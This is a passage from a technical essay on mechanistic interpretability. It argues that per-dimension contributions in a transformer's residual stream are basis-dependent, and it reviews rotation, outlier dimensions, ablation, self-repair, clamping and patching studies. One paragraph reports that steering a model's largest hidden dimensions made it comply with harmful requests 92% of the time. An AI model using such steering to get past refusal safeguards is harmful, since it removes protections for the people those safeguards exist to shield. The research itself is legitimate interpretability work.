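| Pushes for A over B, original | −0.89 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Pushes for A over B, rotated | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Both decompositions are exact. In the original, dimension 3 contributes towards A and dimension 1 against it. In the rotated version, dimension 1 makes the entire contribution towards A, and no dimension contributes against it.

The same rotation applies to every prompt. A different hidden state, (5, 4, 2), becomes about (5.37, 2.68, 3), with contributions of (0.80, 0.40, 0.45), and its logits don't change either.

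Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that we can rotate the residual stream of an entire transformer with RMSNorm without changing its output. We apply one rotation to everything that writes to the stream (the embedding rows and the output of each block), then undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding matrix. RMSNorm doesn't affect this because it divides by the vector's length, which rotation preserves. Every query, key, value and neuron activation is therefore unchanged, so the model gives the same logits on every prompt.

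The proof requires an RMSNorm without a separate gain for each dimension, so we must first fold the gains into the next matrix. LayerNorm needs a further step because it subtracts the mean. Subtracting the mean turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0), but if we first rotate that vector to (1.73, 0, 0), the result is (1.15, −0.58, −0.58). Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream, so that every hidden state already has a mean of zero. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, and the proof applies.

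A few designs are harder to rotate. Gemma 2 multiplies each dimension of a block's output by its own gain just before adding the output to the stream, and nGPT's step sizes also act on single dimensions. We can't fold these numbers into a neighbouring matrix, so a rotated copy would need an extra matrix in each block. The architecture of these models therefore gives the axes a small special role.

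Engineers already rotate real models to reduce the compute and memory needed to run them. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate each block's hidden states so that the first few coordinates capture most of the variation, then delete the last ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large values so that a model can run with 4-bit numbers. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applied random rotations to a model with 200 million parameters. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it does when training starts from a different random seed.

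### Claims about the function and claims about the weights

The original model and its rotated copy compute the same function, but dimension 3 contributes 0.745 in only one of them. That contribution is therefore not a fact about the function, and we can't determine what function the model computes from s_d or the push of a single dimension. Wang presents the decomposition as a mathematical result about normalized networks, but the mathematics supports (1, 0, 0) just as well as (0.298, 0.596, 0.745).

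The dimensions of the original model could still be meaningful. Wang could fairly reply that the proposal explains this particular set of weights, not a rotated copy that nobody trained. We can lay a square grid over a map of Manhattan at any angle without changing the distance between two buildings, but at one angle the grid lines follow the streets. Training may likewise have lined up a model's features with its axes. We can't tell from the formula whether it did, so we would have to examine the trained weights.

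A basis is *privileged* if something about the model makes its axes special. Elhage and colleagues explain that the residual stream shouldn't have a privileged basis in theory, because the model reads from it and writes to it through matrices that could just as well use other axes. If training chose directions without regard to the axes, a typical feature would have about 1/√n of its length in each of the n dimensions. In gpt-oss, that is less than 2%, and each dimension would contain a little of almost every feature.

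### More features than dimensions

Superposition makes it harder still to read single dimensions. Suppose a model with two dimensions has to represent three features of a text: whether it is French, whether it is legal language, and whether it is computer code. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

| Active feature | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) |
| Legal language | (−0.5, 0.87) |
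| Code | (−0.5, −0.87) |

When only the legal feature is active, the hidden state has a dot product of 1 with the legal direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so a later layer can easily distinguish it from the other features. But dimension 1 alone is −0.5 for both legal language and code. Dimension 2 separates those two, but it helps represent both.

This arrangement fails when all three features are active at once, because their vectors cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time. It also works much better with more dimensions. In 2,880 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so a model could store far more than 2,880 features with little interference between any two.

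Having more features than dimensions is a separate problem from the rotation. If a model had no more features than dimensions, and the features' directions were all at right angles, some rotation would give each feature its own dimension, and we would only have to find it. No rotation can give three features their own dimensions when there are only two.

### Dimensions that training singles out

Real models don't fully match the theory. Tim Dettmers found that certain dimensions of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other dimension. Elhage and colleagues looked for these *outlier dimensions* in their own smaller model, counting any dimension that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. They found 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer.

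They also measured *kurtosis*, which is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

The average is over the dimensions of one hidden state, and μ is the mean of its values. If features point in random directions, the values should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. So the model's original axes are special in some way.

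To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike, but the outliers remained. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. A model can therefore perform just as well without special axes in the stream, and the outliers seem to be a side effect of training. By elimination, they provisionally attributed them to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights.

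Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), because each weight's gradient is divided by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Rotating the axes therefore changes Adam's update, whereas plain gradient descent would move in the direction (3, 4) either way. For simplified models in which a weight matrix is the product of two others, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) also finds that gradient descent and the newer optimizer Muon don't depend on the axes, while Adam and RMSProp do.

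Two experiments support the explanation. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models with different optimizers and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. The gradient descent model also predicted text the worst, so it might have lacked outliers only because it had learned less. Caples and Neuhaus controlled for this by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer until both reached the same loss, which took Adam about one sixteenth as many steps. The kurtosis was more than 100 above that of a normal distribution with Adam and about equal to it with gradient descent. This is good evidence that Adam causes outliers in small models. Kaul and colleagues also built a variant of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, and it removed the outliers from models with up to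 1.4 billion parameters.

Special axes could still be a problem for Wang's formula. Suppose one dimension of a hidden state is 20 and the other 2,879 are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis is then about 45, and the large dimension has an s_d of about 0.35, compared with about 0.02 for a typical one. Kaul and colleagues report that the same dimensions are outliers whatever the input, and suspect that they don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text. If so, ranking dimensions by s_d would put the same few at the top for unrelated texts.

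### Dimensions that respond to biology or mathematics

The best evidence for interpreting single dimensions comes from Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), who argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that these large dimensions have meaningful functions. They set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each subject, they then selected the dimension whose removal lowered accuracy the most. With that dimension set to zero, average accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B.

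Picking the worst of thousands of dimensions after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, since each subject had only 50 test questions. But Roh and colleagues also chose dimensions in advance, ranking them by average size on a different set of 50 questions. Removing the top-ranked dimension still lowered scores by 11.4 points on average, so the effect is real.

It is less clear that these dimensions hold knowledge of a subject. Qwen's 22% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that the model could no longer take the test at all. Removing a dimension that makes up much of a hidden state's length also makes normalization scale up all the other dimensions.

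Roh and colleagues therefore looked at which words the large dimensions of Gemma-2-2B respond to. In a question about cellular respiration, dimension 2106 was highest on tokens such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". Across a set of biology questions, 73 of its 100 strongest tokens were biological terms. Dimension 1046 responded to numbers, variables and symbols in mathematics questions. Dimension 334 ranked first in both subjects and responded to words about the question's topic, though its highest value by far was on the start-of-text marker.

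These patterns are hard to explain if large dimensions are only by-products of the optimizer. Both papers may be partly right, because a dimension can be large on every input and still vary with the topic. But the label "biology" doesn't describe everything dimension 2106 responds to, since 54 of its 100 strongest tokens on mathematics questions were general words. Roh and colleagues chose these dimensions to illustrate different roles, and they acknowledge that a single dimension can mix several features.

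They also used the dimensions to steer the model. They took the difference between its average hidden states on questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, and added it to the hidden state, either in full or only in the largest dimensions for that subject. The restricted version did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and the same in 18. It gained 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the full version. With 50 questions per subject, this 1.6-point gap is less than one question. They also report each method's best result over all the settings they tried, so luck could account for some of the gap.

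A second test used the same method to make the model comply with harmful requests. It succeeded 92% of the time with only the largest dimensions, less than 60% with the same number of random dimensions, and 84% with all dimensions. This shows that the large dimensions matter more than others. To test whether the axes themselves matter, we would have to rotate the hidden states at random, choose the largest coordinates again, and see whether steering those works as well.

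Taken at face value, these results support a modest version of Wang's third claim, in which some dimensions of some models respond mostly to one kind of content. But the fact that a dimension responds to biology terms does not by itself explain why the model chose answer C.

### Neurons have axes of their own

Wang calls dimensions of the residual stream "neurons", but evidence about real neurons doesn't show that these dimensions are meaningful units. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward network acts on each real neuron separately, so we can't rotate the neurons' axes without changing what the network computes. For example, the nonlinear function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the residual stream, however, leaves every real neuron's value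 unchanged.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are good units for finding *circuits*, small parts of a model that carry out a particular task. The task was for Llama 3.1 8B to choose the right verb form, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, set the others to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

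Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the behavior they studied, and that removing those neurons eliminated almost all of it. The neurons did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which need separate training. To estimate importance, Arora and colleagues froze the same kinds of terms that Golden does, but they ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

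Arora and colleagues repeated the test with the dimensions of each feed-forward network's output, which are dimensions in Wang's sense because the network adds this output to the residual stream. With an earlier method for ranking units, circuits made of these dimensions had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. The researchers think this is because the nonlinear function gives neurons a privileged basis, while the output has none.

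Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into six groups with labels like "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer. Whether a single neuron can stand for a concept such as "dog" or "California" is a separate question. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

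### Looking for better axes inside a neuron

A special axis can still carry several features. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) say in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that most neurons do. Their method, ROTATE, tries to separate these features using only the model's weights.

We can multiply a neuron's input weights or output weights by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. If the scores have high kurtosis, the vector strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons already known to encode a single concept tend to have high kurtosis in this sense. ROTATE therefore starts with a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a rotated version v (technically a reflection) that minimizes

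−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours vectors that affect few tokens, the rest keeps v close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. After finding a vector, called a *vocabulary channel*, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per weight vector.

With the gains folded in, ROTATE should give equivalent results for a model and its rotated copy. Rotating the stream also rotates the neuron's weights and the unembedding matrix, so the token scores and cosines stay the same. ROTATE replaces the stream's arbitrary axes with the vocabulary, which rotation doesn't change.

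Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model describe each channel and write examples that fit the description. These examples activated the neuron significantly more than neutral examples did for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The corresponding figure for sparse autoencoder features was 33% to 49%. In another test, a language model chose which of five descriptions explained why a neuron was active on a given text. It picked the matching channel 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

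They also removed single channels from the neurons' weights. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on inputs assigned to the removed channel and hardly changed on other inputs. Part of this effect follows from how they assign inputs, since each input goes to the channel it aligns with most. The channels are still a plausible improvement on whole neurons, although many failed the description test.

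### Justifying a choice of units

Anyone who bases an explanation on single dimensions, or on any other unit, can defend the choice by working through these steps:

1. Say exactly what the units are and where in the model they sit. "Neuron 334" could mean a dimension of the residual stream or a unit in one of many feed-forward networks.
2. Identify what makes their axes special. For neurons, it is the nonlinear function. For dimensions of the residual stream, it may only be the optimizer, so measure the kurtosis before and after a random rotation.
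3. Repeat the whole analysis on rotated axes. This needs no retraining, because multiplying the recorded hidden states by a random rotation matrix is enough. Choose the top units by the same rule, and have someone label both sets without knowing which is which. If the rotated axes get equally convincing labels, the original labels say nothing about the original axes.
4. Test each label on new text, including text from other subjects and text on which the unit is only moderately active. Dimension 2106 looks like a biology detector until we give it mathematics.
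5. Compare the units with alternatives by counting how many of each it takes to reproduce the same behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did.
6. Report how many units passed and how many had no clear meaning. Three well-labelled dimensions tell us little about the other two thousand in the same model.

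## Testing predicted contributions by intervening on the model

A dimension's contribution is a share of the model's actual output, but removing the dimension may not change the output by that amount, as we saw in the toy model. To find out what a dimension does change, we have to intervene by changing an internal value while the model runs and observing the result. On Woodward's account, an explanation needs this kind of evidence, and neither Wang's post nor the two abstracts report any.

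### Removing one dimension

Suppose the hidden state is Wang's vector, (2, 4, 5), and a token has unembedding weights of (1, 1, −1). Dividing the vector by its length and multiplying each entry by its weight gives contributions of 0.298, 0.596 and −0.745, which add up to a token score of 0.149. Someone who reads contributions as effects would expect removing dimension 3 from the model to raise the score to 0.894, the sum of the other two contributions.

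If we actually set the dimension to zero, the state becomes (2, 4, 0), and normalization divides by 4.47 instead of 6.71. The score becomes 1.342, so the prediction missed more than a third of the change.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive the correct formula for a change made just before the final normalization. If S is the divisor before the change and S′ the divisor after it:

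change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · old score + (S/S′) · change in contribution

In the example, S/S′ is 1.5, so the change is 0.5 × 0.149 + 1.5 × 0.745, or 1.193, which is correct. When we set one dimension to zero, S/S′ equals 1/√(1 − s_d²), so Wang could use s_d to correct the prediction. But the correction works only at this last step, because an earlier change also alters what the later layers add.

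Zero is also an arbitrary choice. If dimension 3 is usually about 3, we might want to know how much its value of 5 on this prompt changes the score. Setting it to 3 raises the score only to 0.557. Researchers call removing a part *ablation*. Zero ablation replaces the part's value with zero, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its value on some other text. These measure different effects, so a predicted effect is incomplete unless we specify the replacement.

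### When the rest of the model compensates

If the token's third weight is 1 instead of −1, the score starts at 1.640, and dimension 3 contributes 0.745 of it. Setting the dimension to zero again leaves 1.342, so the score falls by only 0.298. Normalization offsets 60% of the lost contribution. This is a simple case of *self-repair*, in which the rest of a model compensates for a removed part.

Larger models have more ways to compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They first calculated the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output added to the logit of the model's top token. Then they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and recorded how far that logit fell. For most prompts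 and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. In the examples they show, a slightly later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less.

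Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, from hardly any to more than the head's original contribution. When it exceeded that contribution, removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

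In their 2024 measurements, normalization alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this figure as rough because such ratios are unstable. The result also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Another part of the repair came from neurons that counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A table of contributions would list 1.0 and −0.7 as separate entries, without showing that the second depends on the first.

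Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think this kind of standing opposition is the single explanation. They gave four chat models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict on each. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

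They then changed the core in steps. On their scale, +1 is a neuron's own value on the statement, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement puts it at −2, well past its value on the false statement. Zero ablation on the false statement puts it at +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

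If later neurons only stepped in when the core failed, their contributions would stay flat for a while and then jump. Instead, they changed in a nearly straight line:

contribution = constant + γ · position on the scale

Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 units also counteract the core in the intact model, and weakening the core's signal only makes them counteract it less.

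In this study, renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% figure, because editing one or two neurons probably changes the vector's length much less than replacing a whole head does. The study also mainly covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected later units that promote or suppress words about truth. Self-repair on general text may well be as messy as Rushing and Nanda found.

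Self-repair makes it hard to interpret an ablation that has a small effect. The contribution might not have mattered, or it might have mattered and something else made up for its removal. Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, because researchers can still find those even if ablation underestimates their importance. That is enough for listing the important parts, but not for checking Wang's formula, which assigns an exact number to each part.

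### Forcing a neuron to extreme values

Instead of removing a part, we can turn it up. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, did this with the "dog neuron" that Wang discusses.

Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Davies reasoned that a neuron that detects a feature in the residual stream should have input weights that point in that feature's direction. So Davies treated each neuron's input weights as if they were a final hidden state, multiplied them by the unembedding matrix and converted the result into token probabilities. This took less than eight seconds on one graphics card for all 458,752 neurons.

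To find the best neuron for "dog", Davies divided each neuron's probability for "dog" by the average of its 100 highest token probabilities. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out, and its weights also decoded to "puppy" and to words for dog in other languages. For "California", Davies used the same method and found neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer. Its weights also decoded to tokens such as "Sacramento" and "LA".

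Davies then *clamped* these neurons, holding a neuron at a chosen value whatever the input. Davies tried values from −500 to 500 with the prompt "My favourite animal is". Strongly negative values brought the probability of "dog" to zero, and strongly positive ones raised it above 90%. Davies also fixed the dog neuron at 145 in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, and asked for its favourite animal. The clamped model always talked about dogs, in one answer praising a breed called "houndshounds", while the unmodified model named elephants, cats, sloths and sometimes dogs.

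The California neuron behaved in the opposite way. After "I live in", the probability of "California" rose to nearly 1 when Davies clamped the neuron to a strongly negative value. Davies calls this curious and suggests that the neuron's position in the last layer affects how steeply the probability changes, but that doesn't explain why a negative value raises it.

One possible reason is that Davies decoded the neuron's input weights, while its effect on the stream depends on its output weights. In Llama, the effect also depends on the gate, a second value that multiplies the first. If the output weights point away from "California", or if the gate is negative, a negative clamp will push the stream toward "California". The label therefore predicted which word's probability would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. This is a serious error for a claim about contributions, because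 such a claim includes the direction of the effect.

Another problem is that a large clamp nearly erases the original state. If we add 500 to the first dimension of (2, 4, 5), the normalized state is about (1.000, 0.008, 0.010). Near the end of a model, clamping a neuron to a large enough value will replace whatever the prompt put there with the neuron's own output direction. We then learn little more from the experiment than from reading the neuron's weights, and it would succeed even for a neuron that is never active in ordinary text about dogs.

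Davies doesn't report what values the two neurons normally take, so we can't tell how far outside their usual range 145 or 500 is. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only within the natural range and levelled off beyond it, so we shouldn't extrapolate from extreme values to ordinary ones. Davies also doesn't report clamping random neurons to the same values, which would show how often some word takes over.

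The other results are suggestive. About 75% of neurons kept the same top token after instruction training, but this training often changes weights only slightly, so most of those neurons might have kept it even if the token meant nothing. When Davies searched for "Dumbledore", the method found a general "wizard" neuron, and clamping it made the model talk about wizards. "Sherlock Holmes" had its own neuron. Davies acknowledges that the method doesn't handle cases where several concepts share a neuron.

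The clamping shows that these neurons can control a word, but not what normally activates them, because a clamp overrides the usual causes of their activity. Every result in the paper is therefore compatible with Wang's alternative reading, that the dog neuron detects a pattern of co-occurring words.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Contributions might predict effects better in a simpler model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. Without normalization there is no shared divisor, so removing a direct contribution to a logit changes that logit by exactly the size of the contribution.

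The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into contributions from the three paths through the network.

| Path | Token with the largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Directly from the current token and its position | " Mrs" |
| Through attention | "ely" |
| Through the feed-forward network | "ATION" |
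| Sum of all three | "E" |

No path ranks "E" first. The model outputs "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score, while each path's top-ranked answer scores too low on the other paths. The decomposition is exact, but a reader who looked only at the top of each path's list would not guess the model's answer.

The individual weights are even stranger. Multiplying the embedding of "IN" by the unembedding matrix gives a direct weight from "IN" to each token in the vocabulary. The largest weight goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

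Such accidents were almost unavoidable in this model. Its 4,096 tokens form 16.8 million pairs, each with its own direct weight, but these weights all come from about 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Training can't adjust each pair's weight separately, so a change that improves one pair disturbs others. Turner and colleagues call weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour *interference weights*.

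They use two measures to find such weights. A weight's *effectiveness* estimates how much the output probabilities change without it. For a direct weight w from one token to another token with probability p, it is the average over the text of

½ · w² · p · (1 − p)

at the positions where the first token occurs, and zero elsewhere. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.01% gives about 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 30% gives 0.105, which is about 500 times as much. So a large weight can have almost no effect if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

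A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when we remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight was harmful. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight, but they measured helpfulness only for their worked examples and for random samples, because measuring it often takes a lot of compute. Since "utions" is never the right answer after "IN", removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only improve the predictions. The weight does little damage, however, because it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight was to "T" and the second was to "E", and the other top tokens were plausible upper-case endings.

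To analyse the rest of the model, they rewrote the feed-forward network in terms of 4,096 features, using a second network that imitates it. They then calculated all the weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in total. Large weights turned out to be informative in some places and misleading in others:

- A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights were to tokens such as " European". These weights were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changed the list.
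- A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down, but some harmful weights stayed near the top.
- A feature that responds to line breaks in code had its largest positive weights from positions in the text. These almost cancel against position information that arrives through attention. Attention also supplies the signal that activates the feature, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from responding to them.

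The third case is awkward for anyone who ranks contributions, because the largest ones nearly cancel and the important ones are negative.

In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful, and the moderately effective ones were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size did much worse. But keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues think a better choice of units would help more than a better ranking.

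This is a very small model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the proportions may differ in larger ones. The warning still applies to Wang's pushes. Each dimension pushes on every token in the vocabulary, and nearly all of those tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Someone who sorts the pushes by size may therefore explain why the model slightly favoured a token it was very unlikely to produce. Weighting each push by the token's probability, or comparing only plausible tokens, would avoid much of this problem.

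### Copying values between prompts

Researchers often avoid extreme values by taking the replacement from another run. In *activation patching*, we run a model on two prompts, such as "the cat sat on the" and "the dog sat on the", copy an internal value from the second run into the first, and check whether the output moves toward the second run's output. The model does produce the copied value on a real prompt, but it may never produce that value together with the other values in the first run, so the results can be misleading.

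Suppose later layers read only dimension 2 of a hidden state. Our two prompts produce the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so dimension 2 is zero in both, and any difference between the model's answers comes from elsewhere. We suspect the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), is important, so we patch only the part of the state that lies along it. That part is 0.71 for the first prompt and −0.71 for the second. Replacing the first value with the second turns (1, 0) into (0, −1).

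The diagonal direction does not carry the difference between the prompts, even though setting dimension 2 to −1 changes the output and makes it appear to. The part that differs between the prompts has no effect on later layers, and the part that does affect them is the same on both prompts. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, credits Makelov and colleagues with showing that patching can mislead in this way, by changing the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

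Patching dimension 1 or dimension 2 alone would have changed nothing here, which favours testing single coordinates. But the diagonal is itself a coordinate in a rotated copy of the model, so testing single coordinates is not reliable in general.

Eftekharizadeh's own experiments show that a misleading result can look convincing. Each multiple-choice question came with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this statement, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The model then had to explain its answer, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the expert's opinion.

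Copying internal states from the answering run into the explaining run moved a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting states from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named, so the 0.194 shift is weak evidence that the states carried the opinion across.

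Next, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the hidden state that encode which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly. Erasing them had a small but reliable effect on the explanation, larger than that of erasing random directions with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh also ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled labels, so that the resulting directions couldn't encode the expert's choice. Erasing those directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

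A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed all the criteria on one measure. A check of the edits then showed that the intervention had changed the hidden state about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random control. Replacing the state's component along one direction can change the state more than replacing it along another, even when the two directions have the same length.

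### A protocol for testing a predicted contribution

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose that researchers evaluate mechanistic claims on five dimensions:

- *Attribution faithfulness*: do the scores agree with the effects of interventions?
- *Completeness*: how much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for?
- *Stability*: do the findings survive a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt?
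- *Causal validity*: are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- *Human interpretability*: can people use the explanation?

Two of their measures for causal validity are simple ratios:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts) / (original performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only those parts intact) / (original performance)

Suppose the model scores "mat" 2.0 higher than "rug". If ablating ten dimensions reduces this difference to 0.5, their necessity is 0.75. If restoring those ten and replacing all the others with reference values gives a difference of 1.6, their sufficiency is 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both numbers with those for random sets of ten dimensions.

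The ratios can legitimately disagree when either of two heads could do a job alone, because each is then sufficient but neither is necessary. We should therefore also ablate the two heads together. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

We could test a claim in Wang's style by replacing one dimension of the hidden state with its average value. Suppose dimension 1,407 of the last hidden state contributes 0.8 to the lead of "mat" over "rug" on some prompt, and would contribute 0.2 at its average value. After correcting for normalization, we might predict that the replacement will lower the lead by about 0.6. The table lists the checks, with example thresholds that we should adapt to the claim and set before running any of them.

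| Check | What to do | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Size and sign | Make the replacement and measure the lead | The lead falls by less than 0.4 or more than 0.8 |
| Replacement value | Repeat with values from other prompts, and record how large each edit is | The effect appears only with zero or with values outside the normal range |
| Random dimensions | Make equally large edits to 100 other dimensions | Many of them lower the lead just as much |
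| New prompts | Predict and measure the change on 200 sentences that played no part in choosing the dimension | Predictions and measurements don't agree |
| Necessity and sufficiency | Ablate the dimension, then keep it and replace the rest | The claim calls it *the* reason for "mat", but both scores are close to those of random dimensions |
| Specificity | Measure the effect on unrelated choices between words | Those change as much as "mat" and "rug" do |

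Testing on new prompts matters because an effect found on one set may not hold on another. When Eftekharizadeh erased the directions in Llama-3.2-1B, the effect on one set of questions was small, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final test set, the estimate had the opposite sign and its interval included zero.

For the last hidden state, the first check is partly a test of arithmetic, because no later layers remain to change the result. It is a stronger test for claims about an earlier layer. If the prediction fails there, we can repeat the intervention while holding the later attention heads, neurons and normalization factors at their original values. If the result now matches the prediction, the contribution correctly measured the dimension's direct effect, and self-repair or some other response in later layers accounts for the difference. If it still doesn't match,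 the formula or the code probably contains an error.

How strongly a failed test counts against a claim depends on how specific the claim is. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test only as "not established", because information might reach the output by an untested route. That is reasonable for a broad claim, such as that a model uses an expert's opinion somewhere. The argument is much weaker for a claim that names one dimension, one layer and one number, and we should give up such a claim if random dimensions do equally well on new prompts.

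Calling a model transparent implies that people can understand it, and Barez and colleagues describe a way to test this. We would show one group of readers the trajectory and the pushes for a prompt, and give another group only the prompt and the answer. Both groups would then predict what the model outputs when we change "cat" to "dog". If the decomposition explains the answer, the first group should predict more accurately.

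## Testing against random networks and rival explanations

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still turns every prompt into hidden states and logits. Researchers call such a network a *null model*. If an interpretability method explains the null model as convincingly as it explains a trained one, we have no reason to think its explanations reflect anything the trained model learned. Even if the method passes this test, a second, incompatible explanation may fit the trained model just as well.

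### Saliency maps of untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports an influential early version of the test, applied to maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The researchers used a network trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it did no better than guessing on new images.

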